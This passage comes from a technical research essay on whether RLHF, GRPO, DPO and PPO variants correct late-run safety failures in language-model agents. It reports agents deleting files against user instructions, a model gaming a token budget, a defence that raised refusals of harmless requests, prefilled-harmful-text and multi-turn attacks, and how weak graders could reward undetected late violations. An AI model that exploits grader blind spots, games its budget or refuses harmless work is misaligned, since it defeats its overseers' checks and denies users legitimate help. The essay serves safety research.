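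The first part of this argument is doubtful because of how transformers are structured. The prediction at token 300 passes through the same number of layers as the prediction at token 3, and attention connects it directly to each earlier token. The second part doesn't account for the fact that all positions share the same parameters, so early positions have no separate set to train. The paper defines the size of the gradient at each position, but its evidence is mainly KL curves and token counts, which don't measure gradients.

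Qi and colleagues measured gradients by position while training Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers. The gradients were largest at the first few tokens, but so was the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct token a low probability. The larger gradients could therefore arise because the early tokens are less predictable, as Lyu and colleagues would expect, rather than because they come first. Separating these explanations would require comparing early and late tokens that have the same probability.

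### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations predict the same result for a response that opens with a refusal and continues predictably. They differ when the important decision comes later:

| Explanation | Where the training signal should be weak | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The harm score is settled | After the point where further text can change the score | A harm penalty that directly trains tokens beyond that point |
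| The text is predictable | Wherever the response continues as the base model expects | Large gradients at tokens that were already almost certain |
| Gradients weaken with position | At late positions, whatever they contain | A large change at a late decision and little before it |

*ShallowDefend* (2026) comes close to such a test. Its model assesses a request before writing a token that records its decision. The divergence between the safety-trained model and a version without safety training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then gradually disappeared. If position alone were responsible, the divergence should have been largest at the start. The result fits both of the other explanations, because the decision largely settles what the model will do and also makes the following text easier to predict.

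The Qwen team's mathematics results also suggest that position has a limited effect. Supervised fine-tuning changed predictions throughout the response, though more so near the start. This training minimizes the same sum of token losses that Bach and colleagues say causes dilution, so if dilution were strong, later predictions should have stayed closer to the base model's.

A long refusal that ends with an unusual list of support services would distinguish between the other two explanations. The harm score would be determined before the list begins, so RLHF with a penalty only for harm would produce no gradient on the list, apart from the term that keeps the model close to its base version. Supervised fine-tuning would produce a large gradient there because the words in the list would be hard to predict. Both explanations can be correct because they describe different kinds of training.

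### Fixed examples and the model's own responses

Young's theorem applies to training on responses that the model writes itself. Young also presents it as covering DPO, but DPO's gradient has a different form. DPO lowers the probability of every token in the rejected response, so tokens that come long after the response has become harmful can still have a substantial gradient, even though the harm score is already determined. DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution in theory, but the training signal they give at each position can still differ.

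Qi and colleagues proposed another possible explanation in 2024 for models that train on their own responses. Once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it seldom writes a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what comes after one. They added that supervised examples have a similar gap, because people don't naturally write a response that starts to give harmful help and then refuses.

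In the four-token example, suppose the probability of "Sure" has fallen from 40% to 1%, but a real poison still follows it half of the time. The gradient at position 3 then falls from 0.10 to 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. It is 40 times smaller only because the model rarely writes "Sure". When it does, the harm score is as uncertain as before, and the third token is as hard to predict.

A token can have a large effect on harm and still receive little training if the model rarely chooses it, even at the start of a response. In the Llama-based model that Yang and colleagues tested, starting with a safety-related token instead of the usual opening reduced harmful responses by 33 percentage points. If the model chose such a token 1% of the time and its usual opening otherwise, the gradient at that choice would be 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.33, or about 0.003. If it chose each opening half the time, the gradient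 would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.33, or about 0.08.

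## Whether failures that begin late are penalized too little

An agent can behave well for 79 steps and then, at step 80, delete files that the user told it to keep. If safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, it may do little to prevent such a failure. Training would then penalize late failures too little and leave agents more dangerous late in a run than early on.

Even when training mostly changed the opening of a model's outputs, this does not show that training would correct a late failure only weakly. The model may have changed little at late positions because it already behaved safely there, or because no late failure occurred during training.

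### When training includes the late failure

Suppose an agent has one chance to break a rule, takes it with probability p, and gets a harm score of 1 if it does. Let r be the probability that a run reaches that step. The violation then adds r × p to the average harm. By the gradient formula in the previous section, the training signal against it is r × p(1 − p). The signal per unit of harm is therefore 1 − p, which doesn't depend on the step.

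Suppose a run that gets the chance to commit a violation does so with probability p = 10%. If the chance comes at step 1, every run reaches it, so the harm is 0.10 and the signal is 0.09. If it comes at step 80 and only half of the runs last that long, the harm is 0.05 and the signal is 0.045. The late violation gets a weaker signal only because it happens half as often. "Too little" should mean a weaker signal relative to the harm, but the ratio of signal to harm is 0.9 in both cases.

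The signal may still be noisy. When a 100-step run gets a single bad score, training lowers the probability of all 100 steps, including the 99 harmless ones. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such scores leave it unclear which part of a response deserves the credit or blame. Over many runs, the harmless steps also appear in runs with good scores, so the errors tend to cancel. The noise slows learning, but it affects an early violation in a long run as much as a late one. Chen and colleagues divide the score among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. This made training more stable, but they didn't test it on late harm.

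If training does correct late violations too little, something else must be weakening the signal. Short training runs, discarded runs, division by length, grader mistakes and discounting could each do this.

### Training runs that end too early

A training run that stops after 50 steps can't contain a violation at step 80, so the agent's behavior at step 80 depends on whether it generalizes from what it learned in earlier steps.

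Safety training has had gaps of this kind. Anthropic wrote on its Alignment Science Blog in 2026 that the vast majority of the alignment data it used to train Claude 4 was ordinary chat without tool use. It now thinks this gap was largely responsible for the models' misbehavior in a test called Agentic Misalignment. The missing tool-use data differed from chat in kind as well as in length, so the case doesn't show that length alone matters.

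A short turn limit can hide failures that begin late. In the *ForesightSafety-SAGE* tests described earlier, allowing ten turns instead of four raised the unsafe rate for "long-horizon instability", in which errors accumulate over many steps, from 62.9% to 80.0%. Across 14 other categories, the rate rose only from 30.9% to 35.5%. Developers who trained an agent on the four-turn version could not have penalized the additional failures. The number of long-horizon cases is small, however, as the percentages fit an increase from 22 to 28 unsafe episodes out of 35.

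Longer training examples can also teach an agent to recover from failures later in a run. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared command-line agents trained on examples of up to 4,000 tokens with agents trained on examples of up to 16,000. With the higher limit, the number of successful runs in which the agent recovered from a failure rose from 61 to 83. A limit of 12,000 tokens was enough for nearly all of the gain, and the longest examples also seemed to make agents persist for too long. The study measured the agents' ability but did not test their safety.

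A model can even learn to shorten the part of a run that matters. *ShallowDefend* first gave its model a token budget for each conversation. The model learned to use up the budget on long replies to the easy early messages, so its replies to the harder messages at the end were cut off or missing. A separate limit for each reply fixed this.

### Truncated runs left out of the loss

Training may discard a run even when it is long enough to contain a late violation. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a model on mathematics with a limit of 20,480 tokens per response. At first they gave a bad score to any response that hit the limit, but this punished sound reasoning just for being long. They then removed truncated responses from the loss, a method they call overlong filtering, and accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 30% to 36%.

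Discarding a truncated solution to a mathematics problem loses little, because only the final answer counts and there isn't one. But a truncated agent run can still contain a safety violation that the grader can see, such as when an agent deletes the wrong files at step 80 and the run hits its limit at step 100.

Suppose 1,000 training runs have a limit of 100 steps. In 800 of them, the agent finishes by step 40, and 16 of these contain a violation. The other 200 hit the limit, and 40 of them contain a violation after step 40. Filtering out the runs that hit the limit removes 40 of the 56 runs with violations from training, including every run with a late violation.

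Agent developers use such filters, with mixed results. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) filtered out runs that exceeded the limit on rounds or length, partly to avoid discouraging long exploration. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that the developers of the coding agent DeepSWE found that filtering stabilized training. When the SWE-Master team tried it, rewards declined steadily and training collapsed.

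Filtering can also change what the agent is trained to achieve. In PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, a second network called the critic predicts the reward, and training strengthens actions that do better than predicted. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) show in *EasyPPO* that removing truncated runs from the training of both networks changes the objective from the average reward, E[R], to the average reward among completed runs, E[R | completed]. In their coding experiment, the average among completed runs rose while the share of truncated runs approached 100%.

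That objective could reward an agent for continuing to the limit after a violation. Suppose 60 of 100 runs finish safely, 20 finish with a violation, and 20 hit the limit. If a safe completion earns 1 and a violation earns 0, the average reward among completed runs is 60/80, or 75%. If the 20 runs with a violation had continued until they hit the limit, the average would be 60/60, or 100%, although the agent would be no safer. Zhou and colleagues' experiments covered coding, mathematics and search, so nobody has shown this happening with safety violations. But *VL Norm* (2025) also reports that overlong filtering produced the longest responses of the methods in one comparison, probably because truncated responses carried no penalty.

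Zhou and colleagues keep truncated runs when training the critic and filter them out only when training the agent. This gives the agent a reason to finish, but it doesn't penalize violations in truncated runs. A developer could penalize these violations by ignoring the missing task score and keeping the safety penalty.

### Division by length

Third, averaging the signal over the length of the run weakens it. GRPO, a widely used relative of PPO, generates a group of responses to each prompt. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO then averages over the tokens in each response, which divides each token's signal by the response's length.

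Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that dividing by length favors long bad responses over short ones. At an advantage of −1, each token gets a penalty of 0.005 in a 200-token response and 0.0005 in a 2,000-token response. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports the same bias and finds that it makes incorrect answers longer. Liu and colleagues also found division by length in several popular open-source versions of PPO, though PPO's published formula doesn't include it.

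GRPO weakens the penalty according to the length of the run, so it penalizes a violation at token 10 of a 2,000-token run as weakly as one at token 1,990. But an early violation can also occur in a short run, where the penalty is strong, while a violation at token 1,990 can occur only in a long one. Late violations therefore get less correction on average. Agents that resist a late temptation also get less credit for it, because GRPO divides positive advantages by run length too.

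Liu and colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO, removes the division. The DAPO researchers instead divide by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight regardless of response length. *Ring-Zero* (2026) criticizes such token-level losses for giving long responses more credit overall. In its experiments, responses kept growing, and doubling the maximum length made them nearly twice as long for little extra reward. Despite this drawback, equal weight per token matches the gradient formula when the goal is to correct one bad decision in a long run.

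Researchers still divide by length when training agents. *Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on a research agent, averages the loss within each run before averaging across runs. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to operate a computer and divides each run's advantage by its number of steps, so that runs with more steps don't have more influence on training. In both papers, this stage of training was meant to improve task performance, so neither shows how dividing by length affects a safety penalty.

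### Graders that miss violations

Training can penalize only the violations that its grader detects. The reviewer in an earlier example caught 90% of violations in the first half of a run and 60% of those in the second half. If that reviewer's verdicts determined the penalty, a late violation would receive, on average, two thirds of the penalty of an early one.

The gap is larger if breaking the rule helps the agent finish its task. Suppose the agent gains 1 point for finishing and loses 2 for a detected violation. It then averages 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 points with an early violation and 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2 with a late one. If the reviewer caught fewer than half of the late violations, training would encourage them.

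Some graders have the opposite bias and penalize early failures too little. Kang and colleagues note that a grader that inspects only the final state can't distinguish a safe run from one in which the agent did something dangerous and later undid it. Such a grader probably misses more early violations than late ones, because the agent has more time to undo them. They therefore check for violations after every step. Their safety score is 1 if no step triggers a hazard and 0 otherwise, and they multiply it by the task score, so a violation at any step reduces the product to zero.

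ShallowDefend scores only the last turn of each training conversation, because that is where the attacks it studies try to obtain harmful content. Earlier turns receive no gradient, so a model trained this way gets no direct correction for giving in before the last turn.

In *RUBAS* (2026), a grader scores the agent's complete trajectory for helpfulness and for the safety of its tool choices, tool inputs and final response. This improved safety on several benchmarks. Grading the complete trajectory removes one reason for missing violations in the middle of a run, but a grader can still overlook them in a long transcript.

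### Discounting in two directions

Reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor γ, which makes distant rewards and penalties count for less. Where the discounting starts determines whether this weakens the correction of late or early behavior.

Suppose the objective adds up a cost c(t) for any violation at step t, discounted from the start of the run:

Total cost = c(1) + γ × c(2) + γ² × c(3) + … + γ^499 × c(500)

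With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 has 0.99^499, or 0.66%, of the weight of the same violation at step 1. Training an agent on this objective therefore does little to discourage late violations.

Now suppose the agent gets one score at step 500, and training discounts it backward so that the action at step t gets a weight of 0.99^(500 − t). The last action gets full credit or blame and the first gets almost none, even if a reckless plan at step 1 caused the bad result.

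| Step | Weight of a violation, with costs discounted from the start | Weight of an action, with a final score discounted backward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 37% | 1.8% |
| 250 | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 100% |

PPO normally avoids the weights in the middle column. The DAPO paper gives PPO's standard advantage formula, which weights a consequence l steps after an action by (γλ)^l, where λ is a second factor between 0 and 1. This weight depends on the delay between the action and its consequence, not on the distance from the start. An agent that deletes files at step 500 therefore gets the full penalty for that action. But if it committed to the deletion at step 80, 420 steps earlier, the plan gets only 0.99^420, or 1.5%, of the penalty (with λ = 1). The plan would be penalized at once if the critic detected the danger in it, because the critic's predicted reward would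 drop at step 80.

Many developers of language models don't discount rewards. GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, and Zhou and colleagues analyze PPO with γ = 1, which applies the final reward in full to every token. Discounting can't explain weak correction of late failures in those systems.

Some methods for training agents can credit the same action differently depending on the length of the run. *AdaStep* (2026) describes two runs of a shopping agent trained with GiGPO. In both, the agent correctly selected the flavor the customer had requested. Because of discounting and comparison within the group, that click got an advantage of 3.33 in the shorter run and −1.51 in the longer one. A safe action that adds steps, such as asking for approval before a deletion, could lose credit in the same way.

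### Training models to recover from a harmful start

The best-known remedy for shallow alignment is to train on responses that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. In a 2024 study, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they put the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, so the model learned to stop partway through and refuse. They also included ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

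They then tested the model by forcing its response to begin with harmful text. The table gives the share of responses that went on to be harmful:

| Harmful tokens supplied | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The test went no further than 40 tokens, well within the range that the training covered. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues tested a Gemma 2 9B model that had received recovery training. After 500 tokens of harmful text, it refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the ordinary version refused in at most 1.3%. Recovery training therefore had some effect at that depth, but much less than near the start.

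Young proposes a penalty that applies at every position. It adds this term to the training objective:

μ × the sum over t of γ^(t − 1) × (1 − the probability of a recovery token at position t)

Recovery tokens are words such as "Sorry" that signal a return to safe behavior. The penalty has strength μ, and the average is over harmful openings chosen by an adversary. Once the harm score is settled, the ideal solution raises the log-odds of a recovery token by μγ^(t − 1).

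With γ below 1, this remedy also favors early positions. Suppose the base model has a 1% chance of writing a recovery token and μ is 5. With γ = 0.99, the chance rises to 49% at token 10 but only to 6% at token 100, and at token 500 it is still about 1%. With γ = 1, it rises to 60% at every position, but Young shows that the total divergence from the base model then keeps growing with the length of the response. The proposal is purely theoretical so far and covers only single responses. Writing "Sorry" isn't enough for an agent, which could apologize and continue deleting files.

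Zhang and colleagues' own method doesn't require further training. They found that the special tokens that mark the start of a model's reply can make the model reconsider when they appear again partway through a response. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software copies the response, adds these tokens to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more. If the model refuses in the copy, the software stops the original response. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused in more than 95% of cases, even after 500 tokens of harmful text, compared with less than 25% after 100 tokens without it.

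A second version reads the model's internal activations at the inserted tokens and uses a simple classifier to decide whether to stop. It stopped nearly all harmful responses in the open models tested, at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. Harmful and harmless responses also became easier to tell apart from the activations as the text grew longer. A model's activations may therefore still contain the information needed to detect a harmful answer while the model continues it.

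ShallowDefend builds on the premise that the start of a reply matters most. It trains a model to write down its decision to comply or refuse before it answers each turn. The training rule checks only this decision and whether an answer follows. With this training, Llama 3.1 8B gave safe responses to 90.4% of multi-turn attacks on average, up from 59.9%, but it also refused 20.4% of the harmless requests in a test of excessive caution, up from 10.0%. The method addresses harm that comes late in a conversation because the model makes a new decision at each turn. An agent that decides to comply once and then works for 80 steps would need further decisions along the way.

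Tests that start a model's output with harmful text measure whether the model returns to safe behavior, not how often it departs from safe behavior on its own. Training a model to recover could make a return much more likely without lowering the hazard of a first failure. In these tests, another model also wrote the harmful text, so the model under test might never have produced it.

### Penalties at the step where the agent went wrong

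Some training methods for agents target the step that caused a violation. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SafeBranch*, worked with agents that carry out household tasks in a simulator, where hazards arise from the agent's own actions, such as leaving a stove on. Their method has four steps:

1. The agent attempts a task, and fixed rules detect any violation.
2. GPT-4o identifies the step responsible, and the software restores the simulator to that point.
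3. With a hint from GPT-4o, the agent proposes a safe action there.
4. The researchers remove the hint and train the agent to prefer the safe action to the original one in that exact situation.

The share of tasks that the agent completed safely rose from 3.1% to 28.1%. Training on whole safe and unsafe runs with DPO gave 0%. Lee and colleagues explain that two whole runs differ in many steps, which spreads the training signal across those steps instead of concentrating it where the agent went wrong. Imitating safe runs gave 21.9%. These percentages match 9 and 7 successes out of 32, so the advantage over imitation may be due to chance.

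*COMPASS* (2026) similarly trains search agents with preferences at the first risky step of a run. Both methods can correct a violation at step 80 as directly as one at step 1, if the run lasts that long and the critic finds the right step. A critic that tends to place errors too late would train the agent to change an action that came after the real mistake.

Kang and colleagues' results suggest that safe behavior learned from examples can largely survive later training that has no safety penalty. They first trained their agent on examples of ordinary tasks, tasks with avoidable hazards, and refusals. It avoided 66.3% of attacks in a safety benchmark. After reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks alone, it avoided 64.3%, while its success rate on a separate set of computer tasks rose from 49.7% to 54.2%. The safety result is a total, so it doesn't show whether avoidance declined more in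 the later steps of a run.

The tests of SafeBranch and of Kang and colleagues' agent are closer to real use than tests that use forced harmful text, because the agents choose their own actions from the start. But their main results are shares of tasks or attacks, not hazards by step, so an agent that became safer only in its first ten steps could score the same as one that improved throughout the run.

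### An experiment that would test the argument

To test whether a training objective penalizes late failures too little, researchers could train copies of one agent with two objectives and compare the copies' hazards at each step. Objective A would have features that might weaken the correction of late failures, such as one score per run, division by length and the removal of truncated runs. Objective B would penalize each violation at the step where it occurs, without division by length, and would keep the penalty in truncated runs. Both would use γ = 1 and the same tasks and amount of computation.

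The experiment would work as follows:

1. Build tasks of up to 100 steps in which the agent gets a chance to break a rule. Place the same kind of chance at a randomly chosen step, so that late chances are no more tempting than early ones.
2. Measure the original agent's hazard at each position.
3. Train several copies with each objective, since results can vary between training runs.
4. On a separate set of tasks, choose versions from A and B with the same total failure rate, such as 10% within 100 steps.
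5. Run these versions many times on new tasks, and compare the hazards at early and late chances.

Matching the total failure rates matters because one objective might produce a safer agent at every step. Suppose agents A and B each complete 1,000 runs. A fails in 30 runs during the first 50 steps and 70 during the last 50, while B fails in 50 runs during each half. Both have a total failure rate of 10%. Among the runs that are still safe after step 50, 7.2% of A's (70/970) and 5.3% of B's (50/950) go on to fail. If the runs are independent and all continue until they fail or reach step 100, about 930 runs per agent would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference in timing. Repeated runs of the same tasks aren't fully independent, so the researchers would need more.

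Interpreting the result requires knowing the original agent's hazards. If it broke the rule at 5% of early chances and 15% of late ones, and training halved both, the trained agent would still be three times as likely to fail at a late chance as at an early one. That difference wouldn't show that training had penalized late failures too little, because training reduced both risks by the same proportion.

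The final test also needs a better grader than the one used in training. If both graders missed the same late violations, an agent could learn to commit them and still appear to have a low late hazard. Reading a random sample of runs more carefully, as described earlier, could reveal such violations.

If A turned out to neglect late failures, the researchers could restore its features one at a time to find the cause. They should vary task length separately from when the chance to misbehave occurs. Dividing by length would weaken the correction of both early and late violations in long runs, while discounting from the start would weaken the correction of late violations even when runs are equally long.

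An agent that has learned to ask before deleting a file at step 5 may also ask at step 80, even if no training run lasted that long. To test this, a third group of agents could train only on tasks where the chances to misbehave come in the first 50 steps. If their hazard at steps 51 to 100 fell as much as that of agents trained on the full range, the training would have generalized to later steps, and short training runs would matter less than argued.
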